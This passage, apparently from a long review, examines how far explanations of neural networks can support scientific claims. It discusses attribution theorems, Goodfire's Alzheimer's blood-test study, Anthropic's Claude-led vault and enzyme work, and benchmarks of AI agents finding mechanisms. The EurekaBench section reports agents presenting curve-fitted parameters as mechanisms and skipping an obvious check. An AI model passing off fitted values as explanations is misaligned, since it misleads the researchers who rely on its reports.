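Similarly, a score of zero does not mean that changing an input slightly from its present value would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a published analysis of clinical trials that made this inference, concluding from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

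The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside the range in question, and that the model belongs to a family flexible enough to combine the same local behaviour with many different shapes elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and attributions describe linear models correctly. The proof does not directly cover networks that process DNA sequences, because each of their inputs can take only a few values.

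The result is also about the worst case. Nobody can guarantee that the methods will beat guessing on every model in the family, but they may do better on the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues also found average-case failures, in theory for random polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the high scores in the ocean test, because that test scored estimates of how much each point had contributed compared with normal temperatures. Integrated gradients can estimate these contributions well and still be unreliable about what would happen if the temperature rose. To find that out, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording the output. In the rainfall example, comparing the outputs at 2.9 and 3.1 degrees is enough to show that the output is falling. This method tests only the model, so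 the real world may behave differently.

### Whether artificial problems resemble real ones

A method that does well on a known-answer test may still do badly on a real problem. The ocean test used a million maps, while real records have fewer than 150 for each calendar month. Its inputs also did not interact, which is the condition under which integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with the same baseline must agree. The Lorenz system has three variables and exact equations, and Higgs and colleagues call it a best case. The chemical rules had no experimental noise. Input times gradient and integrated gradients scored clearly lower on the circles and squares than on the ocean maps, so a good score on one problem does not guarantee an equally good score on another.

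The objection is much weaker when a method or network fails the test. If a network learns the wrong chemical rule from balanced data with perfect labels, it is unlikely to learn the right one from noisy laboratory data. Known-answer tests therefore give stronger reasons to distrust a method or network than to trust one.

*Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (2022) argues that the field lacks correct attributions based on realistic experiments. It compares attributions with the positions of atoms in the binding site and with notes that experts made before the modelling. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* reports that the atoms highlighted by four methods tend to touch the protein. This evidence is encouraging because it comes from real molecules, but many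 atoms in a bound drug touch the protein, so the result is informative only if highlighted atoms touch it more often than others. Contact alone also does not show that an atom is important for binding.

Agreement between methods is easier to check, but it cannot replace a known answer because the methods may all be describing the same faulty network. *Where Black-box Drug-Target Interaction Prediction Models Look* (Vefghi, Rahmati and Akbari, 2026) compared several methods on a network that predicts drug binding. It found that the network responded to plausible chemical patterns, but also to padding, the meaningless filler that makes all inputs the same length. The paper presents its results as a way to criticize the model and suggest hypotheses, which experiments would have to test.

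The ADRB2 test is a practical compromise because the inputs are real and only the answers are artificial. Climate scientists could test explanations of Ham and colleagues' El Niño network in the same way. They could keep the ocean maps, calculate an artificial index from a few chosen regions, add realistic noise and retrain the network on the same number of examples. If the heat maps did not recover the chosen regions, scientists would have little reason to trust them to identify the real ones. A success would be more convincing if the test were repeated with several mechanisms, including one in which a region merely reflects the Pacific's earlier state, as the Atlantic may do.

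## An Alzheimer's blood signal and the vault particle: two company claims from 2026

In 2026, two AI companies announced biological findings that they had reached in different ways. Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the inside of neural networks, examined a network that detects Alzheimer's disease and concluded that it relied on the lengths of DNA fragments in blood. Anthropic had its language model, Claude, do research by searching databases, suggesting hypotheses and analysing experiments.

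These approaches need different checks. Goodfire's finding depends on whether the explanation describes the network faithfully and whether the network learned something true about the disease. When a language model writes a hypothesis, scientists can go straight to testing it, since it hardly matters how the model arrived at it.

### DNA fragments in the blood

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where it circulates in short pieces called cell-free DNA. Because nucleosomes protect the DNA wrapped around them, many fragments are about 167 base pairs long, enough for one nucleosome plus a short linker. Some bases also carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control genes. The pattern of these tags differs between cell types.

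Prima Mente, a company that develops blood tests for brain diseases, trained a model called Pleiades on such data. Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing a base or a methyl group. The company then trained a classifier to predict whether a person had Alzheimer's by combining Pleiades's internal representations of that person's fragments. The classifier's training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis. Patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The researchers kept only fragments from regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease.

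### From internal features to fragment length

In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, written with Prima Mente, described how the two companies investigated this classifier. They first trained probes, simple models that predict a given property from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it.

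To find out what the classifier used, the team trained a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the internal activity h as a sum of patterns d, called features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k$$

Here b is a constant and aₖ is the strength of feature k. Training forces most strengths to zero for any one fragment, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. The team then used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

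That correlation leaves some doubt about what the features represent. For example, a feature that counted methyl groups would also correlate with length, because longer fragments have more places for them. For a more direct test, like the removal test in the halo study, the researchers could trim all fragments to the same length, retrain the classifier and measure how much accuracy it lost.

They also plotted the internal representations in three dimensions, where fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve. They took the curve's shape near 147 and 167 bp, two lengths with known biological meaning, as a sign that the model represents these lengths specially. But they write in one passage that the curvature is lowest around 167 bp and in another that it peaks there. If either a low or a peak can count as meaningful, the match with known biology is weak evidence.

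### A simple model that uses only fragment length

Goodfire followed the explanation with a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression that received only information about fragment length. The team calculated seven measures, such as the average length and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate inputs for only 81 people, and with so many candidates, some will separate patients from controls by chance. To select inputs, the team drew 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of them. Because every resample came from the same 81 people, this procedure cannot remove a chance pattern present across the whole group.

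The important test therefore used 25 other people, from the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing (OPTIMA). The researchers measured performance by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{patient}} > s_{\text{control}})$$

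Tied pairs count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every patient scored higher than every control. If the 25 people were 12 patients and 13 controls, there would be 156 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the model put about 122 of them in the right order. This is different from diagnosing 78 per cent of people correctly.

| Information given to the simple model | AUROC in the OPTIMA group | 95 per cent interval |
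|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated shares of different cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length barely excludes chance and is compatible with anything from a nearly useless test to an excellent one. Its overlap with the interval for methylation doesn't show which model is better, because both scored the same people. An interval for the difference would be more informative. The gain from 0.78 to 0.84 is too small to mean much in a group of this size. With 12 patients and 13 controls, it would mean ranking about nine more of the 156 patient-control pairs correctly.

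Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate, since earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Its researchers are therefore less likely to have read their own expectations into the network. Fragment length was also a plausible signal, because cancer researchers already use it to detect tumours.

### Predictor, biomarker or mechanism

Something other than Alzheimer's could have changed the fragments. If a blood sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. A clinic that handled patients' samples differently from controls' could create a difference in fragment length unrelated to the brain. That difference would be misleading in much the same way as the enzyme preferences in the chromatin data.

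The team tried to reduce such effects by ranking the regions within each person instead of using absolute lengths. Ranking removes a shift that affects all regions equally, but not one that affects some more than others. The OPTIMA group adds some protection, because an artefact would have to occur there too, in the same direction. But both groups come from Oxford, and patients in both may differ from controls in medication, weight or inflammation. Splitting each new blood sample and processing one half immediately and the other after several hours would show how much handling changes the score.

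The researchers also tried the classifier on people with Parkinson's disease and got an AUROC of 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62). This suggests that the score is not a general sign of neurodegeneration. But a handling problem confined to the Alzheimer's studies would give the same result.

Measures of very short fragments were especially common among the 11 selected inputs. Goodfire sees this as support for the idea that disrupted gene regulation produces truncated fragments in Alzheimer's. The team also found genes with plausible links to the disease near the selected regions. But they had already chosen all the candidate regions for their relevance to brain and immune cells, so nearby genes would often look relevant anyway. Comparing these genes with those near the candidate regions that were not selected would show whether the link is stronger than expected.

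Fragment length looks like a promising predictor in two small groups. It would have to work in larger and more varied groups, under a fixed laboratory procedure, to become a useful biomarker (a measurement that reliably indicates a disease). The study does not establish a mechanism, and Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect "artifacts of data collection" instead of the disease. The trade publication GEN went further, reporting that Pleiades had "demonstrated" that fragmentation patterns can act as a new class of biomarkers.

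If the claim holds up, it would advertise Goodfire's interpretability tools and support Prima Mente's diagnostics business. According to GEN, Pleiades is already part of a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom, and Prima Mente hopes to design treatments too. The companies ran all the tests in the January study themselves. They said that validation in larger groups was under way. It could be more convincing if a laboratory with no stake in the result collected and processed the samples.

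### What Anthropic found out about vaults

Vaults are large, hollow protein shells, and a typical human cell is thought to contain about 10,000 of them. Biologists discovered them in 1986 and still don't know what they do. Proposed functions include carrying molecules to and from the nucleus, resisting drugs and supporting the immune system, but mice that lack individual vault components survive.

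Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (4 November 2026) presented a vault structure built from a protein of a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. The researchers studied simpler relatives of the human vault protein. Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues point out in *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules* that bacterial relatives have revealed the functions of other human proteins.

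A search of about 15 billion proteins found relatives of the vault protein in 29 major groups of bacteria and four of archaea, another kind of single-celled organism. Nobody had shown that any of them formed vaults. According to the Dutch news site WATTBA's *Anthropic bepaalt met AI voor het eerst de vorm van een raadselachtig* (2026), the team chose 44 proteins, tried making them without living cells, and put the best 24 into the laboratory bacterium *E. coli*. Fifteen stayed dissolved, and seven of those formed shells that looked like vaults (the preprint's abstract gives eight). The team confirmed the shape of four by cryo-electron microscopy, which combines thousands of images of frozen particles into a three-dimensional structure.

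The phage protein they studied most closely, L05, forms a shell of 96 copies, compared with 78 in mammals, and the shell encloses about 25 per cent more space. To see how the shell is built, the researchers made 15 altered versions of the protein. Some changes near the ends of the shell stopped it from closing and produced open rosettes. Another version had nine repeated segments in its wall, as mammalian vaults do, instead of the usual seven. Its shell held about 20 per cent more.

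These alterations are interventions, like the edits in the Nanog study, so they support causal claims about how this shell assembles. They are also consistent with the researchers' suggestion that vaults changed size during evolution by gaining or losing segments, but they cannot show that this happened.

Claude did much of the work, with human help. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic公布Claude生物学研究成果* (2026) reports that Claude searched the database, helped design the DNA and helped shorten the purification procedure from about three days to 90 minutes. It also processed the microscope data, with guidance from human researchers. A mistake in the search or the procedure would probably have left the team without a shell to photograph, so accepting the structure does not require trusting Claude's reasoning.

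One of Claude's suggestions does need a separate test. Each copy of the protein has a small cavity containing an unidentified molecule, and Claude pointed out that the molecule's shape resembles that of coenzyme A, a common helper molecule in cells. Chemists could check whether it is coenzyme A by extracting it and measuring its mass. Even a match would be weak evidence of what vaults do, because the team made the shells in *E. coli* and the protein may have picked up the molecule there.

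For the same reason, the experiments do not show that the phage makes such shells during a natural infection, though Anthropic's description of "a vault particle found in prokaryotic cells" could easily give that impression. Researchers could investigate the function by deleting the gene from the phage and seeing what changes when the phage infects its usual host. Until someone does such an experiment, the purpose of vaults is as uncertain as it was before.

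### The enzyme system announced in September

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had made a bolder claim about how much Claude could do by itself. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described a system in phage DNA with properties "reminiscent of CRISPR", the bacterial defence system behind biologists' best-known gene-editing tool. The phage system centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A partner gene and a row of repeated DNA segments lie next to the enzyme's gene.

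Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the scientists asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems among 1.9 billion protein clusters. Claude worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to review. In one session, an agent reading raw DNA wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats and searched the literature for similar systems.

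The repeats exist, and laboratory tests showed that the cell copies them into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one infection, these made up up to 8 per cent of the phage's RNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues suggest from this, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that the RNAs direct the enzyme. The team has not yet shown the enzyme acting on these RNAs or any others. A biochemist could test the proposed mechanism by mixing the purified enzyme with the RNAs and looking for newly made DNA.

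Yoon and colleagues also examined Claude's internal signals, and they attribute its recognition of the repeats to signals that respond to repeated DNA. This could explain how Claude found the pattern, but it is not evidence about what the pattern does in a phage.

The announcement annoyed some biologists. One wrote in a widely shared post, which the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed, that finding strange genes next to repeats is often the easy part. The Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review* covers this criticism in *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, along with complaints about exaggeration and earlier work. The blog Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that a biologist in Copenhagen had been studying the same enzymes with his team for four years. If so, Anthropic's claim to novelty is weaker, but its claim that the system deserves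 study is stronger, since another group had independently thought so.

Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, was more favourable, calling the work a major advance because Claude did most of it alone. Both views are reasonable because they concern different achievements. Claude noticed something odd in a database too large for people to read, and nobody knows yet whether the finding matters.

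The vault claim is better supported. The team said that certain proteins form a particular kind of shell, and they imaged the shells and altered them in predictable ways. The comparison of the enzyme with CRISPR may lead readers to imagine a function that no experiment has tested.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in both results, because it sells Claude to scientists. It also runs the laboratory that did the experiments, and the vault preprint's six authors all work there. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* that Anthropic started a programme in June to develop drugs for neglected diseases, although the company says it does not compete with pharmaceutical companies.

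Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes tests of some of Claude's other work by two outside companies. They made 1,320 small proteins that Claude had designed to attach to 15 targets, and 354 of them (27 per cent) worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent. This is strong evidence of skill at design. The companies only had to check whether each protein attached, so they could score the designs without an explanation of why they worked.

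Few explanations get such a clear test. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026), a review of AI in biomedical research, notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but calls the cycle of testing and revising hypotheses "still often anecdotal".

### Finding a law and explaining it

Individual successes do not show how often AI systems find the right mechanism. Two benchmarks from October 2026 tried to measure this by separating the discovery of a pattern from its explanation.

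The history of astronomy provides the standard example. Kepler found that a planet's orbital period T and its average distance from the Sun a follow a simple law:

$$T^2 = k\,a^3$$

Anyone with enough data can fit k. Newton's theory of gravity explained where the law comes from and what k is:

$$k = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}$$

Here G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the Sun. The explanation covers cases that the fitted law does not. Jupiter's moons, for example, obey the same law with a different k because Jupiter has a different mass.

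Researchers at Tsinghua University built MechBench around this distinction. An agent receives limited observations and has to recover both the law that describes them and the mechanism, meaning the hidden parts and relations that produce them. *清华 AI4S 新突破* (2026), an article in the Chinese AI news outlet AI科技评论, reports that OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, recovered the law in 35 per cent of the core tasks and the mechanism in 13.75 per cent. If it found the mechanism only where it had also found the law, it did so for about two in five of the laws it recovered.

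MechBench uses problems with known answers, so it can score mechanisms directly. But different mechanisms can produce the same law, so a low score is the agent's fault only if the observations rule out every other mechanism.

The Tsinghua group also develops SRHarness, software that helps agents find formulas. On a different benchmark, it recovered 94 per cent of the formulas when the problems included their scientific context, but 73 per cent when the researchers removed the context and the meanings of the variables. Part of the success apparently came from recognising familiar science, which would help less with a phenomenon that nobody understands.

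*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses real research problems instead. Its 26 tasks come from six fields, including astrophysics, where some use the CAMELS simulations of galaxies. Scientists have only partly solved these problems, so there is no complete answer to compare with. The researchers worked with experts to write 306 questions about what a good mechanism should explain. For example, a problem about Antarctic ice includes questions about why ice deforms differently when compressed and when stretched.

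Each agent had four hours to run experiments in a simulator and submit a mechanism, both in words and as a program. The team scored the program's predictions on new data. Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged which of the questions the mechanism could answer and whether it broke any basic scientific rules. Both judges were also among the seven models tested as agents.

| | Predictive accuracy | Questions answered | Problems with a broken rule |
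|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The two best agents predicted almost as well as the scientists' own mechanisms but explained much less. The abstract's claim that the agents surpass scientists at prediction is overstated, since none of the seven did so on average.

These figures are an imprecise measure of the gap in explanation. Geng and colleagues took many of the questions from the same research that supplied the human answers, which gives the scientists an advantage. An agent that discovered something the scientists had not thought of would get no credit for it. The scientists also had far longer than four hours.

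Other features of the test favour the agents. The judges could run their own experiments to work out what a mechanism implied. When they had to rely only on what the agent submitted, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4 to 22.7 per cent. Human experts who reviewed some of the submissions also thought the AI judges had been too generous.

Agents did better when they knew what to look for. In two tasks, giving Claude Fable 5.1 the questions in advance raised the contribution of explanations to its overall score by 32.5 and 15.8 percentage points. Scientists facing an unexplained phenomenon don't have a list of questions to guide their search.

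The experts' reviews show more clearly what went wrong. In a task about how worms search for food, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between nerve cells until the simulation matched the data, then presented the adjusted values as the mechanism. In another, about a fusion reactor, Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that a numerical artefact might be affecting its result but did not check, though it could have done so by lowering one setting in the simulator and running it again.

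## Which checks rule out which errors

The researchers in these cases used a fairly small set of checks, and each catches some errors and misses others. In the table, "rules out" means "makes unlikely", because any check can go wrong.

| Check | Error it rules out | Error it leaves | Case that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | A pattern that arose by chance in one training run | Flaws in the data, the architecture or the explanation method | Dark matter haloes |
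| A second explanation method | A pattern that one method creates by itself | A network that has learned the wrong thing, and flaws common to both methods | Gravitational lensing, where seven methods disagreed |
| Removal and retraining | Treating information as necessary for prediction when it is not | A real cause that the remaining inputs duplicate | Dark matter haloes, single galaxies |
| A positive control | A null result from a network that could not have found the effect | An effect fainter than the one in the control | Dark matter haloes |
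| A second simulator or assay | A pattern that belongs to one code or instrument | Errors that both codes or instruments share | Single galaxies, open DNA |
| A known-answer test | Trust in a method or network that fails even on an easy problem | Failure on a real problem that is harder than the artificial one | Artificial ocean maps, drug binding |
| An intervention on the world | A correlation without any causal influence | A different result elsewhere, or a different cause of the same result | Edited Nanog and Sox2 motifs |
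| Independent replication | A mistake or accident peculiar to one team or sample | A flaw in a design that both teams use | None fully; other groups' work on haloes comes closest |

Retraining with new random seeds and applying a second explanation method only test claims about the network. A network can pass both checks and still have learned something false about nature. A second simulator or assay tests whether the finding depends on where the data came from, and a failure on this check is especially informative. The galaxy networks gave wrong answers on galaxies simulated with other codes, which showed that they had not learned a universal relation.

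Removing information and retraining the network tells researchers more when they also test the effect of adding that information. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, describe how particle physicists ran both tests. Giving a network certain physical quantities as extra inputs hardly improved its performance, which could mean that the quantities were useless or that the network had already worked them out from the raw data. Removing all information about them from the data ruined its performance, so the network must have worked them out. Together, the tests identified the information the network used, but not how it used it.

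An intervention is the only check that changes the phenomenon itself, but it supports only the claim it tests. The Nanog edits, for example, did not test the preference for whole turns of the helix.

### Why a perfect model and a perfect explanation are not enough

Researchers might hope to do without outside checks by making their networks more accurate and their explanations more faithful. Oh and Jin argue that this cannot work even in the ideal case. They write f for the true function that connects inputs to outcomes in nature, h* for the trained network and g* for the explanation that a method E produces from the network:

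$$f \xleftarrow{\;\phi\;} h^* \xleftarrow{\;E\;} g^*, \qquad g^* = E(h^*)$$

Each arrow points from an approximation to the thing it approximates, and φ stands for the link between model and world. Researchers measure reliability by comparing the network's outputs with nature's outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the network. Neither comparison uses information about the mechanism that produces the outcomes in nature, so making either one stricter cannot reveal that mechanism.

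Oh and Jin support this with three cases, each with wider agreement between the model and the phenomenon than the last. The first involves the chest X-ray networks that relied on laterality markers. This error became apparent because the markers no longer matched the diagnosis at new hospitals.

Next they consider how patients are positioned for the X-ray, which in the same study had a consistent relationship with the diagnosis in both datasets. If this were true at every hospital that researchers could test, a network that detected disease and a network that detected posture would make identical predictions and get the same test scores. Adding another hospital would help only if the relationship did not hold there. One patient who was ill but positioned like a healthy person would show which of the two a network was detecting, but by assumption researchers never find such a patient. They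 would have to create the case, for example by adding signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, or find a ward that positions everyone identically. To do either, they must already know something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays.

Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a network that agrees with nature on every possible input. Its internal steps may still differ from nature's. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan describes two programs for calculating factorials. To find 7!, one starts at 1 and multiplies upwards. The other turns 7! into 7 × 6!, then 6! into 6 × 5!, and so on, and starts multiplying only when it reaches the end. Both return 5,040. If a natural process worked like one of these programs, no one could tell which from its outcomes. A scientist whose network happened to work the same way as nature would have a true explanation, but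 only by luck, because a network that worked the other way would score equally well.

The argument is sound, but the perfect network leaves less uncertainty than it first seems to. If its predictions were also right when experimenters set the inputs themselves, it would correctly predict the effect of every intervention on those inputs, which may be all that a doctor or an engineer needs. Only the steps between input and output would remain unknown. But researchers could establish that the network was this good only by carrying out interventions, so the evidence would again come from outside the network.

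One possible reply is to build causal knowledge into the network from the start. For example, engineers could design an X-ray network that first outlines the lungs and then uses only the area inside the outline, so that it cannot use the markers. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a network may describe something real, but it does so because the engineers put that structure there. The design also doesn't specify how the network assesses the lungs, and the method it uses for that may be nothing like the disease process.

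Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are more hopeful about this approach. They want to extract causal mechanisms by combining explanation methods with causal reasoning, built-in physical laws such as the conservation of energy, and a search for the simplest equations that fit. They report one success with turbulent flow. SHAP identified the most important structures, and researchers then rewarded a control algorithm for acting on them, which produced a very effective control strategy. This is better evidence than a map alone, because the algorithm acted on the flow.

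Oh and Jin's reply applies here too, since energy conservation and the expectation that nature follows simple laws are both claims about the world. It is legitimate to rely on them, because scientists always interpret data using what they already know, and a well-established law can narrow the possibilities enough for scientists to choose between the remaining ones using new data. But the resulting mechanism is only as secure as the assumptions that went into it.

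### Evidence that connects the model to the world

Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. She argues that it limits understanding much more than the difficulty of seeing inside a neural network does.

Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which can be run with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, even though no coin needs most of its neighbours to be of its own kind. The model showed that mild preferences could segregate a city. Researchers collected evidence about real people only years later, and it gave some limited support to the claim that such preferences actually do. Knowing more about how a computer moves the coins would not have helped to support that claim.

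Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally hard to see inside:

- A network that recognises skin cancer from photographs has strong support, because doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer.
- Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records, has weaker support. Some of its predictions may reflect doctors' decisions to order a test, and not the patient's health.
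- A network that guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites has very little. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although it could have used grooming and the way people pose for such pictures.

Since the networks are equally opaque, Sullivan argues, opacity cannot explain why people can learn more from one than from another.

Boge and Mosig doubt that a strong link to evidence is enough for a model to explain something. AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is closely tied to extensive, high-quality evidence, yet it does not explain why proteins fold as they do. Researchers therefore need to ask what the evidence supports. Thousands of measured protein shapes support AlphaFold2's outputs, but they provide little evidence about whether its internal steps resemble folding. Sullivan's account can accommodate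 this objection because she asks for evidence that the causes or dependencies in the model also operate in the world.

### Explanations as a source of ideas

In *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Carlos Zednik and Hannes Boelsen (2020) defend a more modest use of explanations. They argue that explanations can show which regularity a network has learned and suggest where to look for causes. They imagine asking which changes to a patient's record would lower Deep Patient's prediction of diabetes. If losing weight lowered it only when sleep apnoea was also absent, doctors could investigate whether excess weight causes diabetes mainly in people with sleep apnoea. They admit that such causal inferences are "insecure", because the network may be wrong about real patients. Their position is hard to fault because it requires only that the idea be worth testing.

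Oh and Jin largely agree that explanations can suggest candidate mechanisms, but they say a candidate needs some outside support before it deserves attention, because a faithful explanation does not show whether the model relies on a clue about nature or a quirk of the training data.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that a network's opacity can be completely harmless. Philosophers of science have long distinguished how people arrive at an idea from how they justify it. If scientists can justify an idea without relying on the network that suggested it, it doesn't matter whether anyone understands the network.

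Duede's best example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Gradients showed that three of the measurements mattered most. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured a formula. The formula turned out to be false, because they were able to construct knots that broke it. They then revised it and proved that, for some constant c and every knot K of the type they studied,

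$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space is at its tightest point. The proof's validity doesn't depend on where the idea came from. In the failed first attempt, the gradients led experts to a plausible but false formula, and only an independent check revealed the error.

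Few sciences have anything as conclusive as a proof. In Duede's other example, a network predicted where aftershocks follow an earthquake, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.583 for the existing theory. Researchers then searched known physical quantities and found three measures of stress that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede considers the improved theory justified on its own merits, because it fits established physics and predicts better than the old one. But the researchers selected the three quantities for their agreement with the network, so the network's mistakes could have carried over into the theory. Testing the quantities directly on later earthquakes would give a more independent justification.

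### What defenders of these methods ask for

Nick Oh defended explaining networks after training in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), two years before his paper with Jin. He points out that scientists routinely learn from models they know to be simplified. An explanation that only approximates a network can be useful in the same way, provided researchers state its limits and test what it suggests. Human experts can't fully describe how they reach their judgments either, and researchers can at least inspect a network's internal activity as often as they like.

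Oh illustrates this with a study in which Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Most research has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on two other types of cell and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distance from fat cells to the clusters of hormone-producing cells and found that it was shorter in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

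The measurement improves on the explanation because anyone can check the distance without trusting the network. It establishes an association in the tissue. Testing the proposed mechanism, in which fat cells release substances that disturb their neighbours, would require an experiment, such as growing the two kinds of cell together and apart. Oh's defence and his later argument with Jin are compatible because both rely on evidence from outside the network to settle the question.

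Boge and Mosig say that evidence should come from testing a prediction that the explanation makes and its rivals do not. Their example is Robert Brown, who saw grains from pollen jiggling in water. One explanation was that living matter contains a vital force. Observing more pollen could not have counted against this explanation. Brown instead tested lifeless material, and it moved in the same way, which ruled out the vital force as the cause.

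Agreement with a known mechanism is not a new test if researchers used their knowledge of that mechanism to interpret the AI's explanation. Boge and Mosig discuss a network that recognises tumours with a defect in DNA repair. Its heat maps highlighted mucus-rich tissue, which researchers already associated with such tumours. But the researchers had used that knowledge to interpret the maps, so the match could not also independently confirm the mechanism.

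Boge and Mosig prefer a study of drug-like molecules that act on two biological targets. Shapley values highlighted a caffeine structure in some of them, which suggested that caffeine was responsible for the dual activity. The researchers then found an earlier laboratory study in which a different group of caffeine derivatives also acted on two targets. Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection with caffeine is the only reasonable explanation left. That conclusion is too strong, because a study of caffeine derivatives cannot show how similar molecules without caffeine would behave. They also suggest the right test, comparing a varied set of molecules that contain caffeine with a varied set that do not.

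### How much a second check adds

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of check matters so much. Suppose that 10 per cent of the mechanisms that researchers propose on the basis of explanations are true. Experts find 90 per cent of the true ones plausible, but also 30 per cent of the false ones. If p is the share that was true before a check, a the share of true mechanisms that pass and b the share of false ones that pass, then Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a mechanism is true once it has passed:

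$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 0.25$$

Researchers then test the plausible mechanisms with an intervention, which 90 per cent of true mechanisms and 5 per cent of false ones pass. For 2,000 proposed mechanisms, the numbers are:

| | True | False | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
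| Plausible to experts | 180 | 540 | 25% |
| Plausible, and passed the intervention | 162 | 27 | 86% |

The expert check is useful, since without it the intervention would raise the share of true mechanisms only to 67 per cent. But three out of four mechanisms that pass the expert check are still false. This may be good enough for the exploratory use that Zednik and Boelsen have in mind. A laboratory that can edit cells would need about four experiments for each true mechanism it tested. That would be impractical for climate scientists who had to wait decades for enough El Niños.

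Both checks pass 90 per cent of true mechanisms, so they differ only in how many false ones they pass. The pass rate for true mechanisms divided by the pass rate for false ones, a/b, measures how strongly a pass supports a mechanism. It is 3 for the experts and 18 for the intervention. A proof would never pass a false claim, so b would be zero, which is why the truth of the knot theorem doesn't depend on the network that inspired it.

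The figure of 86 per cent also depends on the checks being independent, meaning that a false mechanism the experts found plausible is no more likely than other false ones to pass the intervention. This could fail if researchers carry out the intervention in the same simulator that the experts studied to form their views. An error in the simulator could make a false mechanism look plausible and then make the simulated experiment succeed. If 80 per cent of the 540 plausible but false mechanisms passed for this reason, 432 of them would survive alongside the 162 true ones, and the share that is true would rise only from 25 to 27 per cent.

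Even a small overlap lets many more false mechanisms through. If the simulator's error guaranteed that a tenth of the 540 false mechanisms passed, and the rest still passed 5 per cent of the time, about 78 would survive, and the share of surviving mechanisms that are true would be 67 per cent instead of 86.

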